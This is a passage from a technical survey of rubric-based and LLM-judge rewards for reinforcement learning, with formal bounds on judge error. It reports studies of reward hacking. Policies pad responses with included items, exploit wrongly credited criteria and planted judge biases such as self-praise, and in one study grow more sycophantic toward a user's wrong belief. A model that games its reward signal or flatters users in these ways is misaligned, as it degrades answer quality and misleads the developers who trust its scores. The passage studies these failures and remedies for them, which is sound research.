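With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended near 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, graded by a separate model, peaked and declined similarly, and by step 450 the policy had lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its scores give 19%). Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with rejected credit starting near 39% and rising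 by about 25 points.

The rejected share can rise just because real improvements become rarer, so that random wrong verdicts make up more of what is new. That cannot fully explain the rise for the weak judge, because the panel's own score also fell after its peak.

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had language models classify them. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the response left unstated, as in the Sun in the sky example. In 29%, the response only touched on the right topic or a related idea. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

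The panel's verdicts can be wrong. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. Each setting also had only one training run.

Before training, the policy could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were. With the medical rubric in its prompt, it scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score the weak-judge run reached without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues use the rubric's effect on the policy to decide when to stop training. They have the policy write with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable the same text is under the policy without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

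### When correct verdicts reward worse answers

A stronger judge did not solve the specification problem. The panel compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without them. On the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a majority winner, the panel preferred the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the original model 82% of the time without it. (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which do not follow from these counts.) The same three models judged both comparisons, so mistakes by the training judge cannot explain the reversal.

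Without rubrics, the panel's average ratings on a seven-point scale were:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This outcome is unsurprising given how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

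Longer responses contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Across stages of training, responses to the same prompt that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). Meeting more criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. This is clearer evidence of padding than of a loss of accuracy per claim.

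The judges in the comparison without rubrics also follow instructions on what makes an answer good. They are told to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, whose physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and things to avoid.

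Better verdicts reduced the damage. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the policy before training.

### Planting a bias in the judge

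Ordinary LLM judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds a single known bias to an ordinary rubric score. A second judge looks for one feature and adds 0.5 to the reward whenever it finds that feature. The original rubric score serves as a stand-in for true quality, though it also has errors.

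The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and on medical conversations (HealthBench), with four planted preferences in each. They counted hacking as starting at the first step by which the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary one and the preferred feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds for these conditions and used the most frequent starting step.

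| Data and planted preference | Onset, step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, a set format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, phrases of blessing | none | | |
| HealthBench, phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
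| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, a set format | none | | |

The benchmark for the first group is IFBench, a test of instruction following, and the benchmark for the second is HealthBench. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All six hacked policies scored lower than the cleanly trained ones, and four scored lower than the untrained model.

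The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means that the feature appeared more often in responses that did well on the task. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. The paper attributes this to ordinary learning, which reinforces whatever accompanies good responses and so spreads the feature before its bonus matters much. The order also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. But there are only six onsets, and the ratio leaves out how often the policy used the feature at the start. The paper suggests that two runs showed no hacking because the feature was rare, and that longer training might have produced hacking there too.

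After onset, the policy's abilities limited how fast use of the feature grew. In five of the six cases, use rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the set format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time when told to, compared with 95% to 100% for the other three. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

A planted bias of this kind causes systematic errors in the judge's verdicts. None of the rubric's criteria reward self-praise, so rewriting them would not remove the bonus for it.

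### Repairing the criteria

One remedy, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looks for specification errors before training by having language models attack and repair each rubric. The attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. In one example, the rubric checks that a response names Paris as the capital of France, and the attacker adds that Paris is in Asia. If the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds.

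On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The attack itself mattered, because a version that also wrote sample responses, but without trying to exploit the rubric, reached 72.8%. The paper also reports the best results in 13 of 15 settings from training three policies on the rubrics.

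The method cannot find defects that its own quality judge misses. It also does not correct the training judge's verdicts, although more precise criteria should make mistakes less likely.

Shen and colleagues use filters to reduce specification errors. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts from eight sample responses and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet, because it separates them poorly. It also removes near-duplicates and drops criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, as these probably have a negative edge. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 to about 20 criteria, and GPT-4o's accuracy reached 70.0% with equal weights. The *Rubric Armor* comparison, which used other models to write and apply the criteria, found a smaller benefit. The equal-weight version scored 72.1%, two points above rubrics written in one go.

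### Changing the weights

Weighting can reduce the noise that correlated criteria share. The bound is smallest when a²/σ² is largest. For independent criteria, this means weighting each one by its reliability, which is its edge divided by its noise variance. The edges are unknown without labelled pairs, so Shen and colleagues use only the correlations between verdicts. They set the weights to Σ^(−1/2) · 1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts and 1 is a vector of ones. This gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated.

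For example, a rubric might have three criteria of equal quality and variance, two of them near-copies with a correlation of 0.9 and the third independent. Equal weights give the pair 67% of the total weight, the new weights give it 59%, and the best weights would give it 51%. If all the criteria are equally correlated, as in the table of bounds, the method leaves the weights equal.

On JudgeBench, the new weights scored 3.3 points higher than equal weights on the same criteria with GPT-4o as the judge (73.3% against 70.0%), and 3.7 points higher with a large Llama model. Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks, before training, 81.3% after training on rewards with equal weights, and 82.8% after training on rewards with the new weights. One weakness is that verdicts also agree when they are right, so without labels the method can reduce the weight of two criteria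 because both track quality well.

Other kinds of reweighting can make results worse. POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ most. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a medical task. Late in training, a stronger judge gave the POW3R policy an average score of 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that POW3R concentrates the reward on exactly the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

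### Dropping criteria at random

Their own remedy, rubric dropout, targets wrong verdicts that a policy can exploit. At every training step, it removes a random share of the criteria and scores all responses in a group on the rest. A trick that fools the judge on one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

GPT-4o-mini gave the training rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold judge on benchmarks whose prompts and rubrics the policy had not trained on. The scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

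| Policy and task | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. On the medical task, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. On science, the run without dropout lost 21.5 points after its peak, and the run with half the criteria dropped still lost 16.4. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain much less from dropout than one who trains past it.

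The paper proves that, before normalisation, dropout changes only the scale of the average advantage and adds noise, which is largest when a response's lead depends on a single criterion. Normalisation also reduces the average advantage of such a response relative to one that leads on many criteria, though the paper does not calculate this effect. Suppose one of eight responses beats seven tied ones on a single criterion. Its advantage is +2.65 when that criterion is kept and zero when it is dropped, so dropping half the criteria at random halves its average advantage. A response that leads on ten criteria still gets +2.65 almost every time.

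Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a copy of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that chance to 50%, and it further improved the gold judge's scores at every model size. Neither version can supply a criterion that the full rubric lacks, such as one that penalizes false statements.

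### Scoring each step of a response

In ordinary GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage, even if a judge applying a rubric has faulted only one sentence. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps would be wrongly rewarded or penalized as a result in 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. In solutions with a right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would be rewarded, while in solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were right but would be penalized. The pipeline introduces these reward errors after the judging, when it applies one number to the whole response.

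In their method, the judge links each criterion to the step it concerns. The pipeline normalises the scores across the group, separately for each step, and adds them to an advantage computed mainly from the answer key. Compared with a single rubric score per response, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.75 points for Qwen3-32B. On AIME 2025, it also cut the share of responses that kept rewriting and rechecking their own steps from 48.1% to 26.5%. The share with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

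The formula does not support the paper's claim that a response can no longer raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. It adds the rubric score to the advantage, so a judge that wrongly credits a step still increases the advantage of that step's tokens. If one response in eight stands out on a step, the addition is again +2.65, as large as the reward for being the only one with the right answer. The method compares steps by number, although the third step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the third step of another. It also requires known answers, which most tasks that rely on rubrics do not have.

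## Margin conditions for judge rewards

A judge's error matters only if it is large enough to change the order of two responses. Margin conditions therefore assume that the best response leads the others by some minimum amount. Statisticians have used them since the 1990s to study how fast algorithms learn to classify data. No published theorem appears to apply them to a judge's scores, so the bounds below without a named source are new calculations.

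### From average reward to the best response

Training raises the average reward, but a designer may want to know how often the policy gives the best response. A margin connects the two, as in the first step of the likelihood proof. Let G be the average amount by which the policy's responses fall short of the top score. If every miss costs at least γ, then

share of responses below the top score ≤ G / γ

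Huang and colleagues use log-probability as the score, but the step works for any score. If a judge grades in whole points, the margin γ is at least 1, and a policy whose average grade is 0.1 below the top misses the top grade at most 10% of the time. If the judge's scores can differ by as little as 0.02, the same shortfall gives an uninformative bound of 500%.

### Three kinds of margin

The gap on a prompt is the difference between the best value and the next lower one. A margin condition can apply to the gap in the judge's scores or the gap in true quality, and it can cover every prompt or only most of them.

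| Condition | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hard margin on the judge's score | The gap in score is at least γ on every prompt | Whether the top-scoring response is good |
| Hard margin on true quality | The gap in quality is at least some fixed amount on every prompt | Whether the judge notices the difference |
| Soft margin on true quality | At most C·t^α of prompts have a gap between 0 and t | Which prompts have the small gaps |

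A bad judge can easily satisfy the first condition. For example, a judge that gives 5 to the longest response and 0 to all the others has the widest margin its scale allows.

The other two conditions come from classification, where an algorithm must guess a label, 0 or 1, from some features x. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, use the hard version, |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every x, which rules out cases that are close to a coin toss. The soft version, often named after Tsybakov, allows some close cases but limits how many. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, write it as

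P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0

At α = 0, the condition imposes no restriction. As α grows, close cases become rarer, and α = ∞ corresponds to the hard margin. *The multi-armed bandit problem with covariates* (Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) extends the condition to choices among many options, such as a judge's choice among responses.

In this literature, a margin speeds up learning. For a set of classifiers with complexity V (its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) and n samples, Massart and Nédélec show that the worst-case excess error is of order √(V/n) without a margin and about V/(nh) with a margin of h. With V = 100 and n = 10,000, a margin of 0.5 lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.02, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. A margin below √(V/n), here 0.1, does not change the order of the error.

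These faster rates don't carry over to judges. They rely on an estimation error that shrinks with more data, whereas a judge's systematic errors stay the same however many prompts it grades. A judge's error also sets a threshold below which a margin is useless.

### When the judge and the truth agree

Suppose that the judge's score s is within ε of true quality r* for every response, and that the best response y* leads every other response by more than 2ε in true quality. Then for any other response y,

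s(y*) ≥ r*(y*) − ε > r*(y) + ε ≥ s(y)

so the judge also ranks y* first. The factor of two is necessary because the judge may underrate the best response and overrate its competitor. With ε = 0.1, true qualities of 0.80 and 0.65 can turn into scores of 0.70 and 0.75. An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt cancels, so ε only has to cover what remains after subtracting it.

Audibert and Tsybakov use the same argument for two labels. If their classifier picks the less likely label, its estimate of η must be wrong by at least |η − 1/2|. The probabilities of the two labels differ by twice that amount, so the gap is again at most twice the error.

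Under a soft margin, judge and truth can disagree only on prompts with a gap of at most 2ε, which make up at most C·(2ε)^α of all prompts. The loss on these prompts is also limited. The judge's favourite scores at least as high as y*, so its true quality is at most 2ε lower, and the average loss over all prompts is at most C·(2ε)^(1+α). On a scale from 0 to 1, with C = 1 and ε = 0.1:

| α | Prompts that may go wrong | Largest average loss in quality |
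|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assumption) | 100% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.0016 |

In the first row, the judge might miss the best response on every prompt, but the response it picks is never more than 0.20 worse than the best. So if ε holds for every response, a designer who only wants good answers doesn't need a margin. The margin is needed to show that the judge picks the best response.

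The table assumes that the policy always gives the judge's favourite response. A trained policy falls short of that by some average amount G on the judge's scale. On prompts where the true gap exceeds 2ε + t, every response other than the best scores more than t below the top, so

share of responses that are not the best ≤ G/t + C·(2ε + t)^α for any t > 0

With G = 0.01, α = 2 and t = 0.1, the bound is 19%, compared with 4% in the table. The rubric bound by Shen and colleagues also compares a lead with the size of the errors, but it assumes the errors are random and so gives a probability of a wrong ranking.

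C and α are unknown in practice. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) examines how much worse an algorithm performs without knowing them when it has to choose between two options in batches. It also notes that at α = 0 the two options' rewards can be arbitrarily close. A developer with a fixed judge has an easier problem, because they could estimate the share of gaps below 2ε directly from true scores for a sample of prompts. The exponent α is useful for predicting how much a better judge would reduce that share. If 20% of gaps are below 0.2 and 5% are below 0.1, then α is about 2 and C about 5, and halving the judge's error would cut the share to a quarter of its current value.

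### Ties in quality and ties in scores

Two essays can tie for best without violating the margin condition. Perchet and Rigollet measure the gap between the best value and the next strictly lower one, so either essay counts as a correct choice. Audibert and Tsybakov's condition also doesn't count exact ties, because it applies only to gaps above zero.

Two *almost* equally good essays are harder to handle. If their true qualities are 0.90 and 0.89, choosing the second counts as a failure even though it is only 0.01 worse. Nearly every good essay has a possible alternative of almost the same quality, because changing one word rarely changes the quality much. A hard margin on true quality is therefore plausible for a final answer that is either right or wrong, but not for an essay.

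Ties in the judge's scores do more harm because they can hide real differences in quality. A judge that grades from 0 to 5 in whole points has steps of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding alone can cause an error of 0.1. The table above therefore applies even to a judge whose only fault is rounding. Such a judge never reverses the order of two responses, but it often gives them the same grade. With a single yes-or-no verdict, ε is 0.5, so no gap on the scale exceeds 2ε.

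A finer scale does not help if the judge uses only a few of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. It tied 67% of pairs, whereas the reference scores tied 16%, and on 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the top score. Choosing the highest-scoring response, with ties broken at random, found the best response 31.6% of the time and achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice.

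Landesberg also gives an example in which the best response has a clear margin in quality but not in score. Four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same grade. Choosing among them at random gives an expected quality of about 0.74, even though the best response is 0.20 better than the next.

Finer verdicts can help in training too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on medical and scientific rubrics, using eight responses per prompt. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings, and fewer groups in which every response earned the same reward in seven of them.

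Ratings led to higher test scores than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, but in only three of eight with a 3-billion-parameter judge. Most of the differences were small. The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings, so the policies seem to have gained more from the ratings' finer distinctions than they lost from the extra errors.

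A judge's uncertainty can also break ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that using only the judge's most probable grade can hide differences that its full distribution over grades reveals. Suppose a judge gives one response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most probable grade is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. In other cases, the averages may differ by too little for a useful hard margin.

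### Answers near the top of the scale

Judges have particular trouble telling good answers apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings are inflated and bunched near the top of the scale, producing frequent ties. When judges rated the same response ten times, at least 20% of the ratings differed from the most common one.

The scale also limits the margin. Because quality is capped at 1, if the second-best response in a batch has a true quality of 0.8 or more, the best one can lead by at most 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the 2ε argument then doesn't apply. As the policy improves, more prompts produce such batches, so the proof that the judge picks the best response covers fewer prompts. The response the judge picks is still at most 0.2 worse than the best one on each prompt. To do better, the designer needs a judge with smaller errors among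 good answers, or criteria that spread those answers over more of the scale.

### Searching through many responses

A larger batch makes close calls more common. If the true qualities of N responses are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two is at most t with probability 1 − (1 − t)^N. For a batch of eight, the gap is at most 0.2 in 83% of cases, far above the 20% that the soft margin condition allows with C = 1 and α = 1.

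The largest error in the batch also grows. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that large errors are exponentially unlikely for each x separately, rather than assuming one ε for all cases. The last column below applies this idea to a judge whose errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. It shows a limit that, 95% of the time, no error in the batch exceeds.

| Responses | Batches with a gap of at most 0.2 | Limit on the errors |
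|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.14 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.20 |

The limit rises slowly because large errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed. They need not be rare for an LLM judge. In the earlier rare-trick example, the judge is wrong by 0.2 on ordinary responses and by 1.0 on the trick. In a batch of good and poor answers without the trick, the true gap of 1 is larger than 2ε = 0.4, so the judge chooses correctly. If the batch contains the trick, 2ε rises to 2, and no gap can exceed it.

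Suppose the judge's error exceeds ε on a share q of the policy's responses. A batch of N contains at least one such response with probability at most Nq. The chance that the judge misses the best response is therefore at most C·(2ε)^α + Nq, where C and α describe the gaps in batches of size N. With q = 0.1%, the second term is 0.8% for eight responses and 100% for a thousand.

This bound covers selection from a fixed policy. Training draws new batches at every step and makes overrated responses more common, which also raises q. A uniform ε would have to cover every response training might reach, including any text that the judge wrongly scores highly, and for most judges that would make ε nearly as large as the scale.

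### Accepting any good answer

For essays, it makes more sense to ask for a good answer than for the best one. A response counts as a success if its score is within a chosen tolerance τ of the top score. Each failure falls short by more than τ, so if the average shortfall is G, failures make up at most G/τ of the policy's responses. This bound needs no margin because the designer chooses τ. If the judge's errors are at most ε, every success has a true quality within τ + 2ε of the best. With G = 0.01 and τ = ε = 0.1, at least 90% of responses are within 0.3 of the best, and the average loss in true quality is at most G + 2ε, or 0.21.

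Under the relaxed theorem by Huang and colleagues, a response is acceptable if it is nearly as probable as the most probable one. For training with reinforcement learning, the theorem still assumes a margin between the acceptable responses and the rest.

Another option is a fixed standard, such as counting an answer as acceptable if its true quality is at least 0.7. With ε = 0.1, a judge that passes only scores of 0.8 or more never passes an unacceptable answer, but it may reject acceptable answers with true qualities up to 0.9. Close calls then occur around the standard instead of between the two best responses, much as they occur around η = 1/2 in classification.

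### Comparing pairs

Asking the judge which of two responses is better removes most ties. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs with the same GPT-5 judge:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad response, which raise the overall figures. When the scores tied but the reference preferred one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so the judge could detect many differences that its scores did not reflect. The improvement was less consistent when the task was to choose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

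*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found the same advantage on a different task, in which two judges estimated how much reward an agent would collect starting from a described situation. The stronger judge ranked the situations more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately. It gave so many scores of 0 and 9 that half the pairs tied, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them.

Comparison still requires a margin. In the same work, every format was close to chance when the true values were nearly equal. Landesberg's judge was right on 66.3% of pairs with small gaps and 94.1% of pairs with large ones.

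### Abstaining on close calls

A developer can also skip prompts on which the judge's decision is close. Suppose training uses a prompt only if the judge's favourite ŷ leads every other response y in the batch by more than 2ε. Then

r*(ŷ) ≥ s(ŷ) − ε > s(y) + ε ≥ r*(y)

so the favourite really is the best. This rule turns a margin on the judge's score, which a developer can observe, into a conclusion about true quality. It needs no assumption about the true gaps, but they determine how many prompts remain. A unique best response that leads by more than 4ε always passes the test, so the rule skips at most C·(4ε)^α of prompts, plus those on which several responses tie for best. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 40% at α = 1 and 16% at α = 2.

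The first self-rewarding models were trained with a mild form of this rule, which dropped a pair when its two grades were equal. Skipping near-ties is most useful when the size of the update doesn't depend on the size of the score gap, as in GRPO when one response beats a group of tied ones. If the judge wrongly favors a slightly worse response, training could then make a full-sized update toward it.

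The rule does not protect against errors larger than ε. Suppose seven ordinary answers have a true quality of 0.5 and score 0.5, but the judge mistakenly gives a worthless eighth answer a score of 1.0. The eighth answer then leads by 0.5 and passes the test.

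## Bounds on likelihood ratios

A developer tests a judge on responses from the old policy, but training then applies the judge to responses from the new one. The margin argument avoided this problem by assuming that the judge's error is at most ε on every response. If training cannot make any response much more likely, it is enough to assume that the error is small on average over the old policy's responses. The bounds and examples below are new calculations unless a source is named.

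### From the old policy's responses to the new policy's

Suppose that no response becomes more than e^B times as likely:

log(π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) ≤ B for every x and y

Summing over responses, the judge's average error under the new policy is then

Σ π_new · |s − r*| = Σ π_old · (π_new/π_old) · |s − r*| ≤ e^B · Σ π_old · |s − r*|

With B = 2, the factor is 7.4, so an average error of 2% can become about 15%. The error grows that much only if training favours exactly the responses the judge gets wrong.

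In the rare-trick example, the strongest optimisation raised the trick's share from 0.1% to 97.8%, so B was at least 6.9. A bound of B = 0.7 would have limited the trick to 0.2% while still allowing good answers to rise from 50% to 100%. The same bound is much more restrictive when good answers are rare, because an answer that starts at 1% can't rise above 2%.

### A theorem that covers judges

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound for any fixed score, which can come from a prompted judge or a rubric. They compare the policy trained on that score with the policy that the same training would produce from true quality. The regret is the difference between the two in average true quality minus the KL penalty. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so in the present notation

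regret ≤ C · Var_ρ(s − r*) / (2β)

Here ρ is the distribution of responses on which the developer tests the judge, and Var_ρ is the variance of the judge's error on them. C is the largest likelihood ratio between ρ and any policy obtained by optimising the judge's score, true quality or a weighted average of the two.

This bound comes from changing the reward gradually from the judge's score to true quality. The regret is at most 1/(2β) times the largest variance of the error under any of the policies this produces. Each of those variances is at most C times the variance under ρ, by the same argument as above. With β = 0.1, C = 7.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 under ρ, the regret is at most 0.37.

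The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact solution of the objective, so it doesn't cover optimisation error. It also doesn't guarantee that C is small. In one of the paper's tests, a Qwen model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer the user had said they believed. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The exact update at β = 0.25, with a judge prompted to reward agreement with the user, raised this to 37.7%. The wrong answer therefore became more than 12 times as likely on at least one question, so B is at least 2.5.

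### Three meanings of "Lipschitz"

A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. For a policy in training, the term can refer to three conditions.

Limiting how much each update can change the log-probability of every response also limits the total change to some B, which gives the change-of-policy bound directly. However, the limits add up over training, so ten updates limited to 0.2 each allow B = 2.

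**Smoothness across responses.** This condition requires similar responses to have similar log-ratios, with log(π_new/π_old) differing by at most L · d between two responses at distance d. Both policies' probabilities add up to one, so at least one response has a log-ratio of zero or less. If no two responses are further apart than D, then B is at most L · D. The condition is implausible for text when distance means the number of changed words. "Air scatters blue light more than red" becomes false if "less" replaces "more", and good training should give the two sentences very different log-ratios.

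**Smoothness from reward to policy.** Similar rewards produce similar policies. Let π_s be the exact solution for the judge's score and π_r the one for true quality, with Z_s and Z_r as their normalising constants. Then

log(π_s/π_r) = (s − r*)/β + log(Z_r/Z_s)

If the two rewards differ by at most ε on every response, the first term lies between −ε/β and ε/β. Z_r and Z_s are averages of exp(r*/β) and exp(s/β) under the old policy, so they differ by at most a factor of e^(ε/β), and the second term lies in the same range. The log-ratio is therefore at most 2ε/β in absolute value. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 2 at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 0.05.

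This last bound compares two trained policies, not the new policy with the old one. It also assumes that the judge's error is small on every response. Under that assumption, the 2ε argument from the section on margins, applied to whole policies, limits the regret to at most 2ε for any β without using likelihood ratios. Likelihood ratios are useful when the judge's error is small on average but large on a few responses.

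### The cost of length

The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A shift of 0.01 per token therefore adds up to B = 5 over 500 tokens, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 148. Multiplying an average error of 2% by 148 gives a bound above 100%, which is not useful. Keeping B at 2 requires shifts of at most 0.004 per token for 500 tokens and 0.0004 for 5,000.

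Shifts in random directions would partly cancel. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, show that if the token log-ratios are independent and normal with variance σ², the variance of the whole response's ratio is e^(tσ²) − 1 after t tokens. At 500 tokens, this is 0.05 for σ = 0.01 but 147 for σ = 0.1. But training raises the probabilities of many tokens in a rewarded response together, so the shifts aren't random. During GRPO training, Cai and colleagues found that token ratios stayed fairly stable across positions, while the ratio for all the preceding text drifted away from 1.

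Guarantees weaken as responses get longer, even when the reward is perfect. Trust-region methods use the old policy's responses to estimate how much an update will raise the reward, and they limit the size of the update to keep this estimate accurate. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the error of this estimate for responses of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The classical bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's own bounds are 8.2, or 4.1 with further assumptions about the divergence, and both still exceed the maximum reward.

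### A conflict over β

The likelihood theorem by Fu and colleagues requires β to be at most about 1/√n, which is 0.01 at n = 10,000. A reward between 0 and 1 is always within 0.5 of a constant reward of 0.5, which would leave the old policy unchanged. With ε = 0.5, the bound of 2ε/β gives B = 1/β, which is 100 at β = 0.01. Keeping B at 2 would require β = 0.5.

A likelihood reward can tolerate a huge B because the theorem treats it as correct by definition. For a judge, a small β removes one cost and increases another. Let p be the old policy's probability of the best response to a prompt, and V the variance of the judge's error on the old policy's responses. Combining the theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues with the KL penalty for always giving the best response yields

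loss in true quality ≤ β · ln(1/p) + C · V / (2β)

where C is at most e^(1/β). The table uses p = 1% and V = 0.0001, which is roughly the variance when the judge overrates one response in 10,000 by a full point and makes no other errors:

| β | Largest B | Loss from the KL penalty | Loss from the judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.30 | under 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.46 | 11 |
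| 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 | about 10^41 |

A bound above 1 is useless on this scale, and even the best β guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.89. A smaller C would lower these worst-case bounds. If C were 100, the ratio needed to raise the best response's probability from 1% to 100%, the best β would guarantee a loss of at most 0.30.

### Why a small KL divergence does not bound the ratio

KL divergence is an average, so a rare response can become far more likely while barely increasing it. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its ratio is 1,000 and B is 6.9, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. Li and colleagues point out that a large shift in token probabilities after one very rare opening also barely changes the average divergence, so no limit on the average can bound the largest shift.

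The harm depends on how large the judge's error can be. If errors are at most 1, that response adds at most 0.001 to the average error. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in average error to √(KL/2) for such errors, so a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise an average error of 2% to at most 12%. A small KL divergence therefore gives a guarantee when the judge's scale is limited, but it must be small for the whole response. At 0.001 per token, a 500-token response has a total KL divergence of 0.5, which allows the average error to rise by up to 0.5.

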